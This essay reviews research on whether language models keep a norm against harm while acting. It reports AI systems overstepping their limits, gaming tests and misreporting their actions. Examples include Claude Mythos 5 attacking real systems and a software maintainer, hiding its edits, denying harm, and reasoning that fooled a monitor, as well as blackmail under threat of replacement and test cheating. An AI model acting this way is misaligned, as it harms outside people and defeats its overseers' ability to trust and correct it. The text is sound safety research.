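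When the program entered half the presses in the Milgram-like condition, final shocks rose from 65 to 101 of 330 runs. This increase seems to support the idea, but forced presses also halve the model's opportunities to refuse, which would make final shocks more common even if the pattern had no effect on the model. For example, a model with a fixed 10% chance of stopping at each button would get through 12 buttons 28% of the time and six buttons 53% of the time.

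Removing comments leaves a record of one-word answers, which may also make the task look like a routine job in which nobody expects the assistant to think about Bob. Or the comments may have mattered for a reason unrelated to Bob's pain. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 had written that the setup resembled Milgram's experiment, that remark would have stayed in its context on every later turn, and the model might have played the admirable person who refuses.

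Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the comments with irrelevant remarks of the same length. If those remarks restrained DeepSeek-V3 as well as its own comments did, breaking the pattern would be enough. If only objections worked, their content would matter. Researchers could also present the same objections as a bystander's, to test whether it matters that the model wrote them.

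Whatever the explanation, this comparison has an advantage over Milgram's variations, which used different people. Running a session does not change what a model has learned, so the same DeepSeek-V3 gave 18 final shocks and refused in all 30 of the other runs. If training had given it something like a norm against hurting Bob, it still had that norm when it gave the shocks.

Without its comments in the conversation, the model may have judged the shocks acceptable as it gave them. To test this, researchers could pause a run just before a press, copy the conversation and ask the copy whether the next press would be wrong. If the copy condemned the press both with and without the comments, the norm would have persisted and something else would have determined the action. If it condemned the press only when the comments were included, removing them would have changed the judgement itself, at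 least for that conversation.

### What the models' moral ratings show

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, described the other experiment in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team stayed closer to Milgram's script and kept the scale of 15 to 450 volts. The models included Google's Gemini, Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT. The researchers told the models that a real student was in the next room and did not say that the experiment was a simulation.

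The models went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. That is higher than the 65% of Milgram's 40 men who did so, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Ben-Zion does not report results separately for each model, so it is unclear whether Kimi resisted here as it did in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the models how moral their actions had been. The models rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that the models understood their actions were wrong but took them anyway.

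The ratings are reasonable evidence that the models' moral judgement persisted, though ranking the shocks is weaker evidence than condemning them would be. Someone who thought the research justified all the shocks could still say that 450 volts was worse than 15. The CTech interview reports that the models judged their own behaviour immoral, but the only ratings it describes are comparisons between voltages.

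A veteran's norms may have changed between the act and the guilt. This is less of a worry with a model, because it learned nothing lasting between the last shock and the question. But the question itself may have prompted the moral judgement. Asking the model to rate the morality of a shock directs it to moral considerations, whereas ordering it to give the next shock directs it to the task. The model might have called 450 volts immoral if asked at the time, even if no such judgement affected its replies to the experimenter.

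The ratings don't measure a pull to stop, because they were given after the session had ended. Evidence of that pull has to come from the session itself, for example from models that refused and then continued when the experimenter insisted. Ben-Zion mentions that some models refused because they were AI systems, but that is an objection to playing the role, not to hurting the student.

The ratings also do not show remorse. A model can rank voltages without wishing it had acted otherwise, just as a reader of Milgram's book can. Researchers could check whether taking part affected the ratings by giving the same questions to a copy of the model that had not taken part. If the copy gave the same ratings, they would reflect what the model knows about electric shocks and ethics rather than anything it had done.

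### Models that know the experiment

Milgram's experiment is one of the most famous in psychology, so these models were almost certainly trained on many descriptions of it. A model may therefore reproduce the famous result because the setup matches those descriptions. This objection applies especially to Ben-Zion's version. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, and most humans obey in the familiar accounts of Milgram's experiment.

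In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much naming a famous experiment affects models' responses. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another, after several of his confederates had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group in about a third of their answers. Bose gave models a text version of the task and told them in only some runs that it was a replication of Asch's experiment.

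When the experiment was not named, gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority in 120 trials. When it was named, the model followed the majority in 83.3% of trials. In some of these replies, it gave the correct answer and then said it was following the group. Two Llama models followed the majority in close to 0% of trials, with or without the name. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols but still named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the majority in 39.2% of trials.

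Bose suggests that the model may have been acting out the role of an Asch participant, or may have taken the phrase "conformity experiment" as a hint to conform. Either way, its behaviour when the prompt names the experiment is poor evidence of how it normally responds to a group. Obedience could be equally poor evidence when a model recognises a version of Milgram's procedure. Pihlakas and Dagohoy replaced the volts with numbered buttons, but their experimenter's final demand includes Milgram's line, "You have no other choice, you must go on."

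Familiarity with Milgram's experiment does not explain everything. Kimi-K2.5 must have learned about it too, yet it never went to the end of the procedure, while LFM2 nearly always did. Familiarity also can't easily explain the gap for DeepSeek-V3, which was given the same story with and without its comments, unless the comments mentioned Milgram. Naming an experiment does not always produce its famous result, either. Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because one has already invested in it. The model showed almost none, even when the prompt said what the experiment was about.

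A model might also treat the session as fiction. If it takes Bob to be a character in a story, it overrides no norm by pressing the buttons. The same would be true of the participants who, Gina Perry thinks, realised the shocks were fake. Bose cites research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompts as unreal. Ben-Zion's team did not tell the models that the student was imaginary, but the models may still have assumed he was.

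The distress is the easiest part to explain as imitation. Accounts of Milgram's experiment describe people who plead, tremble and carry on, so a model that continues the story well should write a troubled teacher, whether or not anything in the model pushes it to stop. Distress would be better evidence of such a push if it also appeared in a setting unlike any famous experiment, increased with the harm, and predicted when the model would refuse. Researchers can also look inside a model for a harm signal, a pattern of activity that marks content as harmful whatever the model then does.

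Some evidence suggests that models defer to authority even without a plot as famous as Milgram's. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research in which models played managers and employees, or principals and teachers. Those in the lower-ranking roles were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests. They may still have been acting as they expected a subordinate to act, so the research doesn't remove the objection about fiction.

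The evidence on conformity is also mixed. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that advanced models went along with a majority, which could lead them to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. Bose found that models ignored the group unless the prompt named the experiment, but this may hold only for the three models he tested, or for tasks as easy as matching lines.

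## The Claude Mythos 5 incident: what the model said while acting and when questioned

Ben-Zion's team asked its models to rate the shocks only after the session had ended. In 2026 two organisations paused Claude Mythos 5 partway through a harmful act and asked it what it was doing. They were Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Both wanted to know why the model had attacked real systems and real people during security tests that did not resemble any famous psychology experiment.

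### A test wrongly connected to the internet

Security testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a practice network. Mythos 5's instructions named a fictional company as the target and said that the model had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

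The model reached the internet early in a session of nearly 1,900 actions and spent much of it trying to publish malicious software. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model got into a real security company's live database. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that install suspicious software in isolation to study it, which would have limited the damage.

In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value and described the episode as closer to an operational failure. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it means interpreting evidence in whatever way favours continuing.

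If Mythos 5 really mistook its victims for part of the exercise, it did not override a norm against harming outsiders. So the investigation had to establish both what the model treated as real and what it treated as wrong.

### How the researchers investigated

Anthropic used four methods, each with a weakness:

- **Reading the reasoning.** Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning between actions, but this text can leave out things that influenced the action.
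- **Pausing to ask questions.** The researchers cut the record off at a chosen point, add a question from a human and collect the model's answer. The answers vary with the wording of the question.
- **Editing the record and rerunning it.** The researchers change something in the record, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful step. The record still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more.
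- **Reading internal activity.** One tool turns the model's internal activity into sentences, and another measures how closely that activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. The first can make things up, and the second gives only scores for single words.

Language models graded most of the results, so a difference between two conditions is more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

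### What the model wrote and what it answered

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged evidence to be real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It attributed 72% of the evidence to the simulation and ignored the question for the remaining 27%.

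On one of those three occasions, the model noticed a protection that looked like the real internet. It next reasoned that publishing the software on the real site would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated, and carried on. This is the closest the record comes to a standing judgement made during the act, though the model condemned the attack only if the site was real.

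The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias somewhat. The acting model had read that there was no internet access, while the copies saw each item without that context. A single realistic detail should not outweigh a plain instruction, but many such details should. If, to use invented figures, the model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation and each detail is twice as likely on the real internet, then after ten independent details the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about ten to one, that the internet is real. The actual details were not independent, since a simulation good enough to fake one would probably fake others, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

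Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model chose its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software. Late in the session it jumped back up to about 40%, after the model condensed its record into a summary and continued from that.

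Nothing the model had learned in training changed during these hours, so the swings must come from the text in its context. They look a little like the change in Judson Mills's schoolchildren, except that the children revised their view of the rule, while Mythos 5 revised its account of the facts. Nothing in its reported answers suggests that it came to think attacking real outsiders was acceptable.

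The share of answers acknowledging possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not read. Some of the denials therefore seem to have been tailored to the audience, as with the Rwandan defendants who adapted their accounts to their judges. But about three-quarters of the private answers still did not acknowledge possible harm, so the audience cannot account for most of the denial.

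When the model conceded a chance of real harm, often as a hedge of around 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers reminded it that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

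Someone who admits that he may be hurting people and that he shouldn't has to either stop or take back one of the admissions. Mythos 5 mostly took back the admission that it might be hurting people, which is close to what Sykes and Matza called denial of injury. It would have had no reason to do so if the rule against hurting people had no effect on its answers. However, training may have taught it only that people object to the answer "yes, this may hurt someone, and I am continuing".

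The internal evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool that produces sentences gave a sign that the environment was real. Its output also sometimes described the model's denials as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

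### What restored restraint

The researchers next edited the record to see what would stop the model. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added technical signs that the site was real. The model then reasoned that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it ended with the words "proceeding regardless" after noting that the site looked real or else was a very complete simulation.

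A single line stating that the target was on the public internet, not a replica, had a much larger effect. The model then never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line stated a fact and gave no order, so its effect is hard to explain unless something in the model weighs against harming real targets. The search for an alternative suggests that this restricted how the model pursued the task without making it less persistent.

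The researchers also tried adding a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped at the points they tested. When the reminder was the latest item in the record, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% after the model had taken one more turn, 45% after two and 40% after three.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. The reminder had less effect once the model had taken a few more actions, much as Milgram's orders had less effect when given by telephone. But the reminder was an order, so the model may have stopped only to obey the user, and not because of any norm about outsiders.

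### The research model that stopped

An unreleased research model of roughly the same ability got into a similar situation. Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and then broke into an outside system. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

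This model was also more willing to admit its bias. When the researchers told it that it had explained away evidence that the situation was real, it conceded the point at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In a separate comparison, Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own record about 23% of the time.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. When Anthropic reran the research model from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would do so within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if the chances were linked, it might never back off.

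The model always backed off when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when they inserted one that the target was simulated. They also asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it accepted the rule but carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the rule didn't apply because the target was simulated, or after narrowing what it would do.

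The model's inability to leave the task may have contributed to its behavior. When the researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its assigned target was gone. The lack of an exit may have acted like one of Milgram's binding factors, but the model may have taken the exit only because it could not complete the task.

### AISI's incident and its follow-up

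AISI had left internet access on in its own test so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

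In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. When people hide what they did, it often suggests they know it was wrong. The model's concealment is weaker evidence of this, because a security exercise might include simulated defenders whom the model is supposed to fool.

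In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the moment just before the model submitted the code. A program with no internet access imitated the outside world, so nobody was at risk. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

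After about four clarifications, most of the model's answers called the attack harmful and out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. Adding a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, but it still attacked in the other three.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models did and what they said nearly disappeared for three of the five when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, but it remained for Mythos 5 whichever question they asked.

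Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file suggesting that he worked with an AI coding assistant, which is common among human programmers. In 12%, it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although that was the actual year.

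In 17% of its answers, the model argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The argument is circular, but one of its premises is the norm against harming strangers. The Rwandan defendants' appeals to good character had a similar form.

These excuses can also mislead the people or programs that supervise a model. Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors on the record of the first incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

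### Mistake, mere knowledge or momentum

The most charitable reading is that Mythos 5 had an intact norm but was wrong about the facts. Claude Opus 4.7, another model in Anthropic's assessment, behaved roughly as this reading would predict when it attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It usually said that the company was real but that it had permission. Its conduct depended on that mistaken belief about permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading.

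Some of Mythos 5's behaviour fits this pattern. The plain statement that the target was real kept it from using its original route. In a later simulated version of the exercise, it took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, but never while its reasoning described both the systems and the people as real. Much of the model's training took place in simulations, which could have given it an honest habit of assuming it was in one.

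But an honest mistake should not persist after 16 corrections, and honest errors should not all favour the attack. Sincere doubt does not excuse going ahead either. A driver who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the shape in the road is a child has to brake. At best, then, Mythos 5's norm against harming people included little concern for finding out whether it was harming them.

On a second reading, the model knows that an attack is harmful, but this knowledge doesn't affect what it does. AISI's replays support this reading, since the model's conduct stayed the same when its answers changed. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders 60% of the time. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If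 the norm had much influence on Mythos 5, it should have appeared more often among the model's reasons for stopping.

The plain statement about the public internet is the best evidence against this reading, because it changed the model's conduct without telling it to do anything. The excuses are weaker evidence against it, since a model that treated the rule only as information would not need to argue that its victims were unreal. But Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task go ahead. If so, the model could produce excuses out of habit, even if no norm was influencing it.

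On the third reading, the norm can govern the model's conduct, but momentum overrides it. This explains why the reminder's effect faded within three turns and why admissions of harm declined as the session went on. AISI found a similar decline even in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When asked after each turn, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although no new evidence supported this.

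Momentum could also explain why one plain sentence worked in Anthropic's reruns when 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. The sentence was in the latest output the model had read, while the clarifications were scattered through a long summary that also described an attack already under way. If the model stopped when the same clarifications came in the latest message, momentum would be the better explanation, but if it still attacked, the norm would look more like mere knowledge.

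On the present evidence, Mythos 5 seems to have had a norm against harming real outsiders, but one too weak to stop it from pursuing an unfinished task unless it had just seen undeniable evidence that the target was real. Its biased reasoning made the norm easier to override by keeping the target's reality in doubt. "Norm" here means only a rule that affects the model's conduct as well as its answers, and these experiments can't show that the model felt any conflict.

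Momentum can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved differently when they started from the same record. Anthropic gave several models Mythos 5's record up to the point where it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. A model may be less likely to continue what another model began. The newer models are also more likely to suspect that someone is testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of their restraint comes from that suspicion.

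## What would count as the machine counterpart of lasting guilt

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes told researchers that an attack would be harmful and then carried on with it, so its answers alone are weak evidence that it held a norm against the attack. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity and its later conduct, which can reveal different signs that a norm persists but are both easy to over-interpret.

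### Harm signals and the standing judgement

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find out whether these numbers carry information about harm, researchers train a linear probe, a small separate program that reads them. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

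score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here each h is an activation, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns large positive totals into scores near 1 and large negative totals into scores near 0. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, −1 and 2, and b is 0. The total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the score is 0.993. Researchers find the weights by giving the model many requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then adjusting the weights, without changing the model itself, until the scores match the labels.

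*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048 requests, half of them harmful, to train and check probes of this kind. The paper studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response gradually instead of writing it from left to right. One probe read the activations at the positions where the response would go, before the model had produced any of it.

| Request and outcome | Cases | Median score | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
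|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model complied | 1,575 | 0.9984 | below 0.061 | near 1 |
| Harmful, model refused | 710 | 0.9999 | below 0.937 | near 1 |
| Harmless, model answered | 698 | 0.0000 | near 0 | above 0.0009 |
| Harmless, model refused | 22 | 0.0079 | near 0 | above 0.917 |

The probe's median score was higher for harmful requests that the model complied with than for harmless requests that it refused. A probe that detected only an approaching refusal would show the reverse, so the harm signal usually remains when the model complies. But the signal was weak in at least a tenth of the cases where the model complied with a harmful request. The model may have complied in those cases because it had not detected the harm, much as some of Milgram's participants may have obeyed because they thought the shocks were fake. The model refused only 22 harmless requests, and a few of those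 scored high, so the probe probably detects something about refusal as well.

A probe can show that a signal is present in a model, but not that any later step in the model's processing uses it, so the signal may not influence what the model does. Similarly, an outside auditor may be able to predict bankruptcy from a company's accounts even if the managers who decide its spending never look at them.

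*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that harm and refusal correspond to different directions (weighted combinations of activations) in a model's activity, and that one can be strong while the other is weak. The models registered harmful content as they wrote it, even in some cases where they had not registered the request as harmful. Chua and colleagues then trained two models so that the two directions rose together, and attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about a fifth as often as before. That would suggest that the harm signal was already present and only needed to be connected to behavior. However, the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which would have reduced harmful answers anyway.

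A harm signal is also not enough to establish a norm, because a model can represent what people consider wrong without having any rule of its own. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found that 14 models distinguish between moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. This structure emerges as a model learns to predict text, before its developers train it to act as an assistant. At that stage, it will continue a ransom note as readily as a confession. When Yu and colleagues altered the activity that represents these concerns, the models' moral responses shifted predictably. The concepts therefore influence what models say about moral questions, but a different test would be needed to show that they influence what models do.

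Evidence about a model's own acts comes closer to showing a standing judgement. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's internal activity indicates the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. "Aware" may mean only that activity associated with transgression is present, which could also happen when a model reads about someone else's crime.

A harm signal that met three conditions would be good evidence of a standing judgement, even if it did not stop the act. It should be present during the act, unlike the moral ratings that Ben-Zion's team collected after the simulated shocks. It should respond to what the model is doing and not just to the topic, so it should be stronger when the model writes a fraudulent letter for a swindler than when it copies the same letter as evidence for a court. And weakening the signal should make the model judge the act more leniently.

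### Emotion concepts, pain and the pull to stop

A pull to stop must affect what the model does, and a probe cannot show that effect. Researchers have to strengthen or weaken the relevant activity and see whether the model's behavior changes, a method called steering.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for 171 emotions, including guilt and remorse. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each emotion, without naming it. To calculate each direction, they averaged the model's activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The "guilty" direction made words such as "conscience" and "blamed" more likely.

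They then had an early version of the model act as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the direction for desperation raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening the direction for calm lowered it to zero. Weakening the direction for calm raised it to 66%.

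Nervousness acted most like a pull to stop. In ordinary runs the model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead. When the researchers weakened nervousness, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. Something like unease therefore seems to have made the model less likely to blackmail, and to have been present in some runs where it did so anyway.

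But the other emotions don't fit a simple picture of conscience. Calm, which one might expect to be the opposite of nervousness, also restrained the model, as did both happiness and sadness. Desperation, a form of distress, drove it towards the wrongful act. Signs of distress in a model during a harmful act therefore wouldn't be enough to show whether the distress opposed the act or helped cause it. The model's words may not help either. In coding tests, strengthening desperation made the model cheat more often, with no clearly visible sign of emotion in what it wrote.

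*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that moderately strengthening the activity that marks an act as transgressive made the model more likely to take the action, while strengthening it a lot led to refusal. Moderate activity may just keep the forbidden option in view. The notes also describe a pattern associated with guilt and shame that became active when the model proposed emptying some files to get around a problem with deleting them. It looks as though the pattern pushed the model to stop and failed, but only steering could show whether it pushed at all.

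A direct test would measure the "guilty" direction just before each harmful step the model considers, including the steps it then takes. The direction should become more active as the harm increases, and strengthening it should make the model stop sooner. Researchers would also need to apply the same steering during a dull but harmless task. If the model quit that task just as readily, the steering would have produced a general reluctance to continue rather than an objection to the harm.

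In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for pain in 25 models that anyone can download. They wrote 200 short sentences, half describing five kinds of pain and half describing things that resemble pain in one respect, such as fear or anger. One of the five kinds was moral injury, defined as being forced to act against one's values. They subtracted each model's average activity on the other sentences from its average on the pain sentences, and the resulting direction separated the two groups well in every model.

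Scores along the direction varied with who was being hurt. Tagliabue and colleagues placed the models in 420 short conversations and expressed each score relative to that model's average. Conversations in which the user mistreated the model averaged +0.43, neutral ones −0.35, and ones in which the user was suffering −0.60. Accusing the model of moral failure gave +0.48, but this reflects being accused, not having done something wrong. The low score for users' suffering does not support reading the direction as concern for others, but the model had not caused that suffering, and a test of guilt would need conversations in which it had.

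Steering with this direction made models more likely to cause harm, which is nearly the opposite of a pull to stop. Steered models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, up from 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when they had nothing to gain. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it motivates the model to escape. The researchers had previously trained these models to stop denying that they could feel pain, so the public versions may behave differently. Only a fifth of the painful sentences described moral injury. Because these were averaged with sentences about grief, humiliation, confusion and physical pain, the results cannot show what activity moral injury would produce alone.

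Neither study shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about experience, and Tagliabue and colleagues say their work does not address whether models can suffer. A program that learns to predict human writing needs some way to represent guilt, because guilty people write differently from innocent ones. Sonnet 4.5 used the same emotion directions for its own replies, its users and fictional characters. For example, its "guilty" direction became active when a user wrote that he had forgotten his mother's birthday.

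### Memory and the habit of apology

Simpson's guilt over My Lai lasted for decades, while most conversations with a language model leave no trace in the model. Even within a conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stayed active from one passage to the next. The model's internal directions for emotions followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The researchers point out that a model can look back at earlier text, so it might respond consistently to something it did without carrying a continuous feeling about it.

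Anything that lasts must therefore be stored either in a record that the model reads again, such as a file of notes, or in the model itself through further training. A record could count even though a different model could read the same notes and apologise for something it never did, because the notes supply only the memory. Different models responded differently to the same record of Mythos 5's attack, so the differences must have come from the models, and a norm is one thing that could produce them.

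Apologies are a bigger obstacle, because a polite assistant apologises whether or not it has broken a rule. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a short account of research by Sofroniew and colleagues, notes that models may say they are sorry when they make a mistake, and that training pushes them to act like a character with human traits. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Apology to Action* that Claude Opus 4.8 apologised in a game even after both players had cooperated. The words of an apology are therefore almost no evidence of lasting guilt, and researchers need to look for an after-effect that politeness would not produce.

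### Disclosure and repair

One candidate is unprompted disclosure, in which a model reports its own violation. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 small programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. The instructions told the model to follow a written specification and not to edit the tests, and said the task would be accepted when all five tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. After finishing, the model submitted a report in which it could mention the problem.

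Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of runs. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain their failure to disclose it clearly.

It is less clear that the models thought they had done wrong. Ozer and Nti later added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and none of the seven models they tried cheated in 280 runs. Many of the models that cheated earlier may have assumed that the user cared most about passing the tests. If so, they did not override a norm against cheating, and those that mentioned the conflict were giving the user useful information. Disclosure is better evidence when the instructions clearly forbid the act.

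Making amends at a loss to oneself is a second candidate. Ufeoshi and colleagues studied it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers told two copies of a model the result of the previous round. Each copy could apologise and, in one experiment, take over part of the other's penalty as compensation. Both copies then chose again.

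Apologising, paying compensation and behaving better did not always go together. When one copy had defected alone, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Mistral also apologised after the other player had exploited it, then kept defecting even when that player cooperated.

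The researchers assigned the earlier outcome, so no model had actually chosen to defect. The compensation was also nominal, since the game ended after the next choice and the adjusted penalties affected nothing. A real sacrifice for a model would be giving up something its training has led it to pursue, such as finishing its task. Mythos 5's persistence with its security exercise suggests that some models would find this hard.

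### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train models to confess misconduct. OpenAI describes doing this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then testing them on tasks about twice as long as the training tasks.

Such training could make models much easier to supervise, but it also makes a confession weaker evidence that a norm persists. Suppose, with invented figures, that before this training, models with an intact norm confess to 40% of their violations and models without one confess to 5%. If the two kinds are equally common, a confession raises the probability that the norm is intact from 50% to 89%, since 40 ÷ 45 = 0.89. After training, the rates might be 90% and 80%. Supervisors would then learn about far more violations, but a confession would raise the probability only to 53%. The same problem arises with the Rwandan prisoners who could shorten their sentences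 by confessing.

Confession training might also give the model a new norm of reporting without affecting the norm it broke. A model could then report a theft promptly and steal again in the next session. To tell whether the broken norm persists, researchers would have to look at conduct that the training did not reward, such as repairing the damage or avoiding a repeat of the act.

Models are also poor at describing themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test. The correlation between their general self-descriptions and their behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about capable AI agents in general. Their answers seem to come from a theory of how AI systems behave rather than special knowledge of themselves.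 A confession about a particular act is easier to trust, because one can check it against the record. A model's explanation of why it acted, or its assurance that it would not do so again, deserves much less weight.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour being predicted. Confession training might likewise change the misconduct it is meant to reveal.

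### Recovery after retraining

Further training can permanently suppress a norm, or only appear to. Researchers could train a model to comply with requests it used to refuse, then count how many examples of refusal are needed to restore the old behaviour. People relearn a forgotten language faster than they first learned it, which shows that they had kept some of it. Similarly, a norm that returns quickly might have survived in some form.

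Suppose that a model that has never learned to refuse harmful requests needs 10,000 examples, while the retrained model needs only 200. The second model has evidently kept something that the first one lacks. But it may have kept only its knowledge of which requests are harmful, or a general ability to refuse, and either would speed up relearning. Three comparisons would help:

- A model with the same knowledge of harm that had never learned to refuse would show how much that knowledge contributes. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that it could contribute a lot, since their models registered harm even as they complied.
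- Teaching the retrained model an arbitrary rule, such as refusing to discuss beekeeping, would show whether it simply learns any refusal quickly. If it needed only 200 examples for that as well, its quick recovery would say nothing about the old norm.
- Researchers could give examples from only one area, such as fraud, and test the model on stalking and poisons. If refusals returned there too, the retraining had probably suppressed a general norm without erasing it.

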